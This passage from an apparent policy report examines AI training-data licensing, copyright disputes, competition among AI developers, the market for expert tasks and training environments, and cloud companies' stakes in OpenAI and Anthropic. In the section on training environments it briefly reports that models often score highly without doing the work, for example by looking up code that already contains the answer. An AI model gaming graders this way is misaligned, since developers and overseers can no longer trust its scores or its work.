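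If the judges agree, European publishers would have a stronger claim over new articles in AI answers than over old ones in training data. National courts may still find other limits. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models had memorized song lyrics and could reproduce them.

### Who can afford a licence

Where the law or a website requires developers to pay for data, the form of the price affects competition. Suppose a publisher charges every developer $10 million a year for its archive, and two developers each earn $200 a year per customer.

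| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 million | 200,000 |
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Fixed licence fee | $10 million | $10 million |
| Fee as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 25% |
| Fee per customer | $0.20 | $50 |

The large developer would hardly notice the fee, but the small one would have to raise its prices by a quarter to recover it, or offer a worse product without the archive. This can happen even if the publisher doesn't intend it and the large developer has no exclusive deal. An established company might even prefer that everyone pay, since the fee is a much heavier burden on its smaller competitors.

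Any one licence matters less to developers of frontier models because their other costs are so high. A developer that could afford GPT-4's estimated $78 million in computing could probably find $10 million a year for a valuable archive, but fifty such licences would cost $500 million a year, which would be much harder to afford. The heaviest burden falls on small companies and universities that adapt existing models to medicine, law or a less common language, because they need specialized text but have little revenue.

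Sellers can avoid some of this harm by charging by use or revenue, or by giving small buyers a discount. They have little reason to do so if a few large customers already provide most of their income. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, legal scholars responding to the Like Company case warn that a rash judgment could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals supply the AI systems. They also doubt that this would settle whether creators consent or how to divide the money.

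### The rights holders' case for payment

Rights holders answer that someone has to pay for the text to be written. Szpunar (2026) notes in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that press publishers argue unpaid AI summaries of their articles threaten their survival. A newspaper that loses readers to these summaries will send fewer reporters to council meetings, and developers will have less new text to train later models on.

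Some evidence supports the worry that chatbots reduce the supply of new training data. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on the site fell by about 25% compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Posts by experienced users fell along with those by beginners, so the site lost more than easy questions.

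A licence fee paid to the site's owner would not necessarily have prevented this decline, because programmers stopped posting once they had a quicker way to get answers. The argument for payment is more convincing for news, textbooks and other work that people produce for a living. It also applies better to new work than to old archives, which already exist.

Rights holders also argue that a developer that copies millions of works and waits for lawsuits has in effect set the price at zero. Few writers can afford to sue alone, and the authors in Bartz recovered $3,000 a book only because they could sue as a group and because Anthropic had used pirate sites. On this view, corporate control over data remains when developers can copy freely, but it moves from publishers to AI companies, which then charge the public for what they have built.

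This is a good reason to doubt that free copying is neutral, although small developers and public researchers benefit from it too. Thomson Reuters' related legal claim, that Ross had harmed a new market in licences for AI training, is weaker because such a market exists only to the extent that developers need permission, which is the point in dispute. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this type of argument in 2025.

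### Compulsory licensing in India

Under a compulsory licence, AI developers would pay copyright owners but would not need their permission. Radio stations in many countries already work this way, paying a set rate to play any recording without asking each musician.

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed such a system for AI in its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and owners could not opt out. Developers would pay a percentage of their worldwide revenue from the resulting AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. A new non-profit body, made up of organizations that represent copyright owners, would collect the money and distribute it to creators who had registered their works.

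This kind of royalty would treat the two developers in the table more equally. At an illustrative rate of 1%, the large one would pay $100 million a year and the small one $400,000. A start-up with no revenue would owe nothing. The small developer may also lack the lawyers to negotiate with thousands of publishers, and the royalty would remove the need to do so.

Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, dissented from the proposal, which it saw as a tax on innovation. It wanted an exception for text and data mining that copyright owners could opt out of. Many creators object instead that the proposal would give authors no way to keep their work out of AI training. Dividing the money would also be difficult, because a novel and a set of product reviews might contain the same number of words, and nobody can reliably measure how much either contributed to a model's abilities.

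The requirement of lawful access may limit the plan's effect more than any of these objections. A compulsory licence would take away copyright owners' power to refuse permission, but it would not require Reddit to allow crawlers or a newspaper to lift its paywall. Developers would still have to negotiate with whoever controlled the site.

The department invited public comments until early February 2026. The working paper has no legal force, and Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act to put the plan into effect.

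### Training on openly licensed text

Developers can avoid having to ask permission by using only works that are out of copyright or whose owners let anyone reuse them. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal and colleagues assembled eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, old books, government documents, code and video transcripts. They checked the sources for false licences, because people sometimes upload other people's work and label it as free to use.

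They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing but on a lot of unlicensed text. Comma did especially well on tests of coding and academic knowledge but worse on tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because the collection contains few of the blogs, chats and hobby sites where people describe ordinary life.

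This disproves the claim that developers can't build a useful language model without unlicensed copyrighted text, but it doesn't show that they could build a frontier model that way. Llama 2 was two years old when Comma appeared, and the versions compared were the smallest in their families. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of nearly the same size, had trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored much higher.

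The shortage of openly licensed text is a serious obstacle. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources many times to train the larger Comma model on two trillion tokens, and a model eventually learns little more from repeated text. GPT-6 Astra and the open model Apertus 1.5 each used more than five times as much text. But the public datasets used to train open models like Apertus can include ordinary copyrighted web pages, so Apertus does not show that openly licensed text is sufficient.

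Developers could extend the supply of training data with synthetic data, for example by having a model rewrite open textbooks as exercises, dialogues and worked solutions. But if that model had learned from unlicensed books, the new text would be only partly independent of them. Many AI companies' terms also restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models. Governments could add to the supply by digitizing library collections and releasing publicly funded research under open licences. This would help mostly with older and scholarly material, so developers would still need access to other people's websites for current news.

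## Developers that reached the frontier without a search engine or social network

OpenAI and Anthropic began building language models without a search engine, video site or social network. So did DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Google and Meta already held some of the world's largest collections of user data, so they should be ahead of all the others if data holdings decided who leads in AI.

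### Comparing data-rich and data-poor developers

Google is at or near the front, but it shares that position with companies that started without a data platform. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that only OpenAI and Google set new records on the index between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic has since joined them. In November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

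| Developer | Data from its own platforms | Computing power | Capital | Standing on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search records, YouTube, Gmail, Docs, Maps | Its own data centres and chips | Profits from its other businesses | Set index records in March and November 2025 |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | Its own data centres | Profits from advertising | Its Llama models once led the open-weight field, but Chinese models have replaced them |
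| OpenAI | None at first; now ChatGPT and Codex sessions | Largely from cloud companies; a projected $19 billion for research and development in 2026 | Investors and sales | Set most index records from April 2025 to March 2026 |
| Anthropic | None at first; now Claude chats and coding sessions | Largely from cloud companies | Investors and sales | Slightly ahead of OpenAI on various benchmarks in November 2026 |
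| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Little | Less than the leading US developers | Less secure | The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones |

The last row leaves out Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, because it runs large shopping sites and a cloud business and so is not short of data.

Meta's decline in open models is good evidence that platform data is not enough to keep a developer ahead. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) observed that the open models people discussed had almost always been Meta's, but that over the previous year they had all come from China. Meta fell behind even though it also had money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without platform data.

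Neither result shows how much such data helps. The companies with the most data also tend to have the most chips, money and researchers. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Five rows in a table can't separate the effect of data from the effects of these other resources. Without YouTube, Google might have been further behind, or it might have done just as well. The comparison also includes only developers that succeeded, so it would miss a start-up that gave up because it could not get the data it needed.

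Timing is another problem, since OpenAI collected much of its early text before websites began blocking AI crawlers. The Chinese developers help address this problem because they started later. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the closed models' lead did not grow, given how much more computing power their developers have. Some of the open models' progress comes from distillation (training on another model's outputs), so their developers may depend indirectly on data that the leaders gathered.

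### How much extra data improves a model

Researchers have measured what additional text does for pre-training. They track a model's loss, a number that is high when the model predicts unseen text badly and falls as it improves. A common formula for it is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
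- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- A and a are constants that determine how fast the loss falls as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for data.

The last term, B/D^b, is the part of the loss that comes from limited data. In 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind fitted the formula to hundreds of training runs while designing its Chinchilla model, and got B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. With one trillion tokens, D^b is about 2,290, so the data term is 410.7 divided by 2,290, or about 0.18. With ten trillion tokens it is about 0.09, and with a hundred trillion about 0.05.

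Each tenfold increase in data therefore roughly halves the term. Going from one to ten trillion tokens cuts the loss by about 0.085, while going from ten to a hundred trillion cuts it by about 0.045. If a rival has collected ten trillion tokens from the web and a platform owner has ten times as much usable text, the extra text helps the owner only about half as much as the last tenfold increase helped the rival.

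These figures are mainly of historical interest. Researchers at Epoch AI later re-estimated the constants and got different values, so the general shape of the curve is more reliable than the numbers. The formula also gives every token equal weight, although text from a chemistry textbook is more useful than spam.

The quality of the text matters a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of model recipe and dataset, using one publicly known recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Models trained on the newest dataset matched the results of those trained on the oldest with one-twelfth of the computing power. Newer model designs reduced the computing power needed by much less, a factor of 3.7.

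All of those datasets were public. The improvement came from broader crawls and better ways of extracting and filtering text, which any capable team can learn. Data can therefore matter most in pre-training without giving platform owners much power. However, the experiment used very small training runs and fairly easy tests, so the ratio may be different at the frontier.

Progress at the frontier has been much faster since early 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own software. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

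The cause is not clear. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied all the delayed improvements at once. This fits *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The loss figures show that a company without a search engine or social network had not reached a limit on pre-training, at least for code, but they can't show how much of the later improvement came from data.

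Pre-training loss also does not capture a growing part of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A developer with enough web text may still lack good tasks for this later stage.

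### The argument over barriers to entry

People disagree about whether data is a barrier to entry partly because they define barriers differently. Abbott and Marar's Mercatus Center paper, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, treats the price of data as an ordinary cost of starting a business, like the price of a factory. Under the paper's definition, a cost is a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than a policy meant to fix it would.

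Under this definition, even if the cost of data kept every newcomer out of a market, it would not be a barrier if forcing companies to share would do more harm. That is a reasonable test for whether governments should act, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a company has power over its rivals, because it combines that factual question with the policy one.

Their factual argument is that developers can crawl the web, buy from data brokers, license archives or generate synthetic data, and that anyone can scrape the public Facebook and Instagram posts that Meta trains on. Scraping those posts is technically possible, but platforms' terms often forbid it, and a site may sue to enforce its terms, as Reddit has.

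Abbott and Marar also point out that GPT-4 had a large lead in September 2023, but seventeen developers had produced better models by November 2024. They add that ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use in December 2025, compared with 14.6% for Gemini, even though Google had far more user data when the competition began. This is strong evidence that an existing stock of data does not guarantee customers. It is weaker evidence about the prospects of newcomers today, who would have to compete with OpenAI and the data it has collected from ChatGPT's users.

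In a later article, *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, Abbott (2026) argues that data can be valuable without being indispensable. A legal assistant, for example, needs court decisions and a law firm's own documents more than a large general archive. He adds that the gap between closed and open-weight models would widen if large companies' data gave them a decisive advantage, but on some benchmarks it narrowed from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

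The example of the legal assistant is convincing for specialized products, although the owner of a legal database can refuse to supply it, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross. The argument about the narrowing gap between closed and open models is weaker, because it compares the wrong groups. OpenAI and Anthropic sold closed models without owning a large platform, while Meta gave away open-weight models and owned two of the largest platforms. The narrowing gap therefore does not show whether companies with little data were catching up with companies that had a lot.

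In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Meyers and Bourreau (2025) found that datasets had been less of a bottleneck than authorities feared, because many developers train on public archives such as Common Crawl. They made exceptions for datasets with a single owner and for records of how people use a service. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing to AI developers, supported the project, as did the French and Belgian telecoms regulators Arcep and BIPT. CERRE states that the views are the authors' own.

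The OECD's count of language-model developers grew from 9 to 47 in just over two years, which also suggests that the need for data has not kept newcomers out. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period, and a developer that reached the best combination of quality and price usually kept its place for only a few months. But a company can enter this market without coming close to the frontier. Many developers avoid the cost of pre-training by adapting somebody else's open-weight model, which requires much less data.

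In 2023, however, Vipra and Korinek expected AI developers to seek closer ties with large technology companies, which controlled most of the data that people generate online, including emails, photos and documents. They wrote that developers might run out of professionally edited text as early as 2024. The language model with the most training data at that time had used 1.87 trillion words, and they cited an estimate that the public internet contained only about 100 trillion.

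Events have supported only part of this argument. Developers now report training on more than ten trillion tokens, and OpenAI's loss has been falling faster than before, so a shortage of edited text did not stop progress. OpenAI and Anthropic formed close ties with large technology companies, but mainly to get computing power and money. The forecast was right that developers would compete and pay for high-quality text.

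This paper's funding does not suggest an obvious bias. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon support the Brookings Institution, which published it, and Vipra had a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper still called for close scrutiny of large AI developers and their ties to companies like these four.

The Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, warned in 2024 that exclusive licences could shut out newcomers. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) wrote that this risk had partly materialized, but they still rated concerns about training data as moderate and considered computing power the most serious bottleneck. They cited OpenAI's licensing agreement with News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's with the *New York Times*, reportedly worth $20–25 million a year.

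The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither provides much evidence that a lack of platform data kept a well-funded developer from pre-training a strong general model, and both accept that particular datasets can be hard to replace. They disagree mostly about how common such datasets are, and whether records of how people use AI will become hard to replace too.

### Synthetic data as a substitute

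Synthetic data can sometimes replace human data that a developer cannot obtain. It works best when a computer can check the result. To create reasoning examples in mathematics, a developer can:

1. Give a model a problem with a known answer.
2. Have it write many different solutions.
3. Discard the solutions that reach the wrong answer.
4. Train a model on the ones that remain.

According to Küsters and Kullas, DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly synthetic, and this significantly improved the model's mathematics and coding.

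Programming offers similar opportunities because software projects often come with automatic tests. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a method in which a language model inserts a bug into working code. If the bug makes at least one existing test fail, the developer has a new exercise, which a model solves by making the test pass again. Another project, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the public site GitHub. It kept only those that had usable tests and met other conditions, which left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

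All of this requires computing power, but not a search engine or social network. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that synthetic data replaces one scarce input, data, with another, computing power, because a developer has to run a model many times to generate and check the examples. A company with little data but plenty of chips can do this, while a university usually lacks the chips.

Meyers and Bourreau were more doubtful in 2025 and wrote that synthetic data had proved less promising than hoped. They worried about its quality and how closely it resembled the original data. Developers have since used it widely, which suggests that this judgment was too pessimistic for mathematics and code. It may still be right for work that a computer can't easily grade. No automatic test shows whether a contract protects a client well or whether an audit missed something important, so developers pay lawyers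 and accountants to help.

### The market for expert tasks and training environments

A training environment is a simulated workplace where a model can practise. One common type is a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model might have to build a table of revenue by region from a messy file, and a grader, which is either a program or another model, compares the result with a correct table.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, in a study published by Epoch AI. Their interviews and the firms' own estimates provide the best public information on prices:

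| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, and rarely up to $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The tasks are expensive partly because the people who write them are expensive to hire. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the head of Mercor, a large supplier, describes a move from low-skilled crowd workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. Quality control adds to the cost. Models often get high scores without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the answer, so suppliers have to revise their graders many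 times.

The computing power needed to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at 500,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, this costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells tasks and benefits if developers decide that cheap ones waste money, but its calculation is easy to check.

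A developer buying 10,000 tasks at a non-exclusive price of $1,000 each would pay $10 million, or $40–50 million for exclusive rights. In either case, computing at Mechanize's rate would add about $24 million. The exclusive price is less than 0.3% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026, so this data costs a leading developer little compared with chips. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, which is more than most other companies could spend.

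#### Whether exclusive deals keep rivals out

Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and gives them exclusive contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel. An exclusive contract stops rivals from buying one set of tasks, but they can ask another supplier to write similar ones. More than 35 companies had entered the business by January 2026. Excluding rivals would be much easier in a narrow field, where only a few people know the work or one company owns the software that a realistic environment has to copy.

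Scale AI had been one of the biggest sellers of training data, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several competing developers largely stopped buying from Scale so that Meta could not learn which data they wanted most. They moved to suppliers such as Surge and Mercor. Sacra's *Labor and Distribution Edge over Fleet* estimates that Mercor had annualized revenue of about $1 billion by February 2026.

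This suggests that Scale was useful but replaceable. Meta gained staff and expertise, but not the power to cut off its competitors. The outcome might be different for a supplier with exclusive access to a certain kind of expert.

#### How soon followers can buy the same data

Lambert (2026) writes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that leading US developers pay very large sums for new environments and datasets, and that companies just behind them, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. He considers this a neglected reason for the Chinese developers' progress, which others tend to credit to distillation. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such environments contributed greatly to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

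The discount may partly reflect how models learn. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because the developer has no better attempt to reinforce. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, and one said a developer might discard a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time. A task that has become too easy for the leading model may therefore still be useful for a weaker one, and the supplier can sell it again.

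Lambert does not say how long followers wait for data, and contracts between suppliers and developers are private. The four-month gap in overall capability is only a rough guide, but followers would probably be further behind if they had to wait a year for essential data. This suggests that they either wait less than a year or manage with other data.

The delay may matter more as developers move into new kinds of work. Public code gave every developer a large supply of programming exercises, but no equivalent of GitHub exists for accounting, law or health care. Lambert expects it to be harder for open-weight models to keep up in those fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* already reports a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, although differences in computing power or developers' priorities could also explain this.

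### Chat logs and workplace data

Developers can buy tasks from experts to find out what people need from AI, but a developer with many users can learn this directly. When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix an error, rejects the first attempt and accepts the second, the developer gets a realistic task and a judgment of two answers without paying an expert. Interconnects expects this kind of data to be the first area where closed developers can clearly pull ahead, because people use products such as Claude Code and Codex for real work every day.

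Small companies can also benefit from customer data. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, uses its customers' data to create training tasks. Kourabi and Patel say this kind of data allowed Cursor and its rival Windsurf to post-train competitive models without the resources of a large AI developer. Both companies needed a popular product first, but not a general search engine or hundreds of millions of users.

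Google has the most to gain from workplace data. It owns Docs, Sheets, Slides and Gmail, so it does not have to build imitations, and it can see how hundreds of millions of people use the real products. OpenAI had to buy imitations of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates web pages. Buying them is not a large obstacle, since 300 at $20,000 each would cost only $6 million. Records of what people do in the real products are much harder to copy. Google has also tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes it harder for others to build realistic imitations.

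Even so, Google had made little use of this advantage by early 2026. Kourabi and Patel estimated that it used less than 5% as much computing power to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pre-train it. They expected internal politics to slow the use of workplace data more than technical problems would. The US court's findings on Gemini also showed that Google had not turned its search records into a clear advantage for its chatbot. A company's privacy promises to customers may also prevent some uses of its data altogether.

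It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that the advantage has moved from web text to records of people working with AI. Developers' spending shows that they value realistic tasks, and their settings and privacy notices show that they want permission to train on conversations. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on a large product's usage records. The major developers could run this test but have not published results that would settle the question. Meyers and Bourreau also called the importance of these feedback loops uncertain, but warned that their effect on competition could be very large.

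Usage records can also protect a company's position without improving its model. A chatbot that remembers a customer's projects, preferences and past mistakes is more useful to that customer than an equally capable chatbot that has to start again. Meyers and Bourreau suggest that users might need a right to move their history to another service. Küsters and Kullas raise the similar idea of requiring large chatbots to provide complete exports that other software can read.

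Such a right would make it easier to leave ChatGPT, but it would give a new developer only the records of people who had decided to switch. The American and European orders to share search data would not provide the missing records, because they bind Google and do not cover conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic began without users' data but now hold some of the records that would be hardest for a newcomer to get.

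## What cloud companies gained from investing in OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need a search engine to start, but they did need data centres, and they owned none large enough. They paid for computing partly by selling shares, or a portion of their revenue, to the companies that rent it out. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. All three also build their own AI models. Much of what outsiders know about the original contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

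### How the investment returns as cloud spending

A developer has to pay for training before the model earns anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the figure to approach $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026. AI chips were also scarce. In late 2023 developers reported waiting months to rent them, and one said it was impossible to get them without an existing contract or payment in advance. A developer that sold a stake to a cloud company got access to chips as well as money.

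Suppose a cloud company pays $4 billion for 10% of a developer, and the developer agrees to spend $4 billion on that company's cloud over four years. Suppose also that the cloud company spends 60 cents of every dollar of those fees on chips, electricity and buildings.

| Cloud company's cash over four years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pays for the shares | −$4.0 billion |
| Receives cloud fees | +$4.0 billion |
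| Pays to provide the computing | −$2.4 billion |
| Net cost of the 10% stake | −$2.4 billion |

The cloud company gets $4 billion of shares for $2.4 billion, and it reports the fees as revenue even though the money was originally its own. If the developer collapses after two years, the cloud company has invested $4 billion, spent $1.2 billion on computing and received $2 billion in fees, so it is down $3.2 billion but still has the servers. One cloud company wrote in an internal document, which FTC staff read, that if its partner defaulted, it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself.

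The discount disappears if the cloud company could have rented the same servers to somebody else at the same price. It would have earned the fees anyway, so the shares would cost it the full $4 billion. Microsoft and Amazon both said in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, so circular spending was probably worth less to them than the example suggests. They still gained a very large customer that had committed for years.

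### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and internal analyses. The companies supplied information until September. According to press reports and company statements, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. To protect trade secrets, the FTC's published study often attributes a contract term to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

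At least one contract let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Investors used these rights to different extents, and the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily work.

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019. Several partnerships also limited what a developer could offer to other cloud companies. In at least one, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before releasing it on the investor's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers.

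Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested. One cloud company said publicly that different teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for the deal.

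The findings on information matter most for control of data. Investors variously received:

- access to models, training methods and other intellectual property
- the developer's finances, sales figures and customer counts
- early knowledge of what chips and data centres future models would need, which one investor compared to a "crystal ball"
- the developer's staff, who worked inside the investor's teams, and whom one company called the main route for passing on technical knowledge

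At least one investor could use the outputs of models from the developer it funded and planned to train its own models on them. At least one developer sought training data from its investor's products. A cloud company that sells many developers' models can see which ones customers use most, including models from developers in which it has no stake, while developers without a cloud platform lack comparable information about their rivals.

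### What the study left open

The FTC staff did not decide whether anyone had broken the law or whether the partnerships had harmed competition. They had questioned only the five partners and said measuring the effects would require evidence from other companies. They listed possible effects to watch, including less computing power for other developers, higher costs of switching cloud providers and an information advantage for investors.

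Two of the five commissioners voted to publish the study but dissented from that list. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He still wanted the FTC to prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, suggested that future work could examine whether such contracts impose design requirements that restrict speech.

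The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, went further than the staff, saying in a press release that the study shed light on how these partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The dissenters had the stronger argument about effects, since nobody had asked the start-ups. Their objection does not weaken the findings about what the contracts contained.

### OpenAI's looser ties to Microsoft

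OpenAI has since gained more freedom to choose its suppliers. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in January 2025 in return for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. It gave up that right too when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to the companies' joint announcement, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after the restructuring and had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

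In exchange, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in computing contracts signed by OpenAI, with some contracts counted at their maximum value. Microsoft's share of that total is about a third, and Oracle's is larger, at roughly $300 billion.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud, although they would normally appear on Microsoft's first. Microsoft therefore kept its access to the technology but lost most of its power to stop OpenAI from working with other cloud companies.

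### Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued the two companies' combined holdings at more than $300 billion at the offer price. The listing documents contain much more detail about their relationship with Anthropic than the FTC could publish.

| | Amazon | Google |
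|---|---|---|
| Projected stake after the listing | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary voting rights | None | None |
| Least that Anthropic must spend with it | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Further funding, as described in October | Up to $15 billion, as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones | Up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and other conditions, less up to $10 billion for shares bought at the listing |

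According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which earn the same returns as ordinary shares but generally carry no votes. A company organized by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders in general. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Amazon and Google therefore cannot outvote the founders or choose most directors.

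Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic could still grow. Amazon also holds loans that it can convert into shares, and converting them all would have raised its stake to 23.8%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the October filing that the contracts cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, but that each investor can waive its own cap. These caps therefore give Anthropic little protection from an investor that wants more shares.

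The spending commitments bind Anthropic more tightly. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion, including $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the companies deliver it. The total is about 17 times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic can end one of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, though it can cancel some undelivered capacity from Microsoft.

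Most of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon by April 2036 cannot come from Amazon's own investment. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Even if it supplied the further $15 billion, its money would cover less than a third of the promised spending. The rest has to come from customers and other investors.

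Anthropic's contract with the chip company Broadcom is closer to a pure loop, because Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in Anthropic's debt instead of cash for chip rent. The normal interest rate is 9% a year, and the interest is added to the debt, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some bargaining power. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) found more than $750 billion in computing deals, with more of the money going to Google's chips and Elon Musk's SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. The SpaceX agreements are easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

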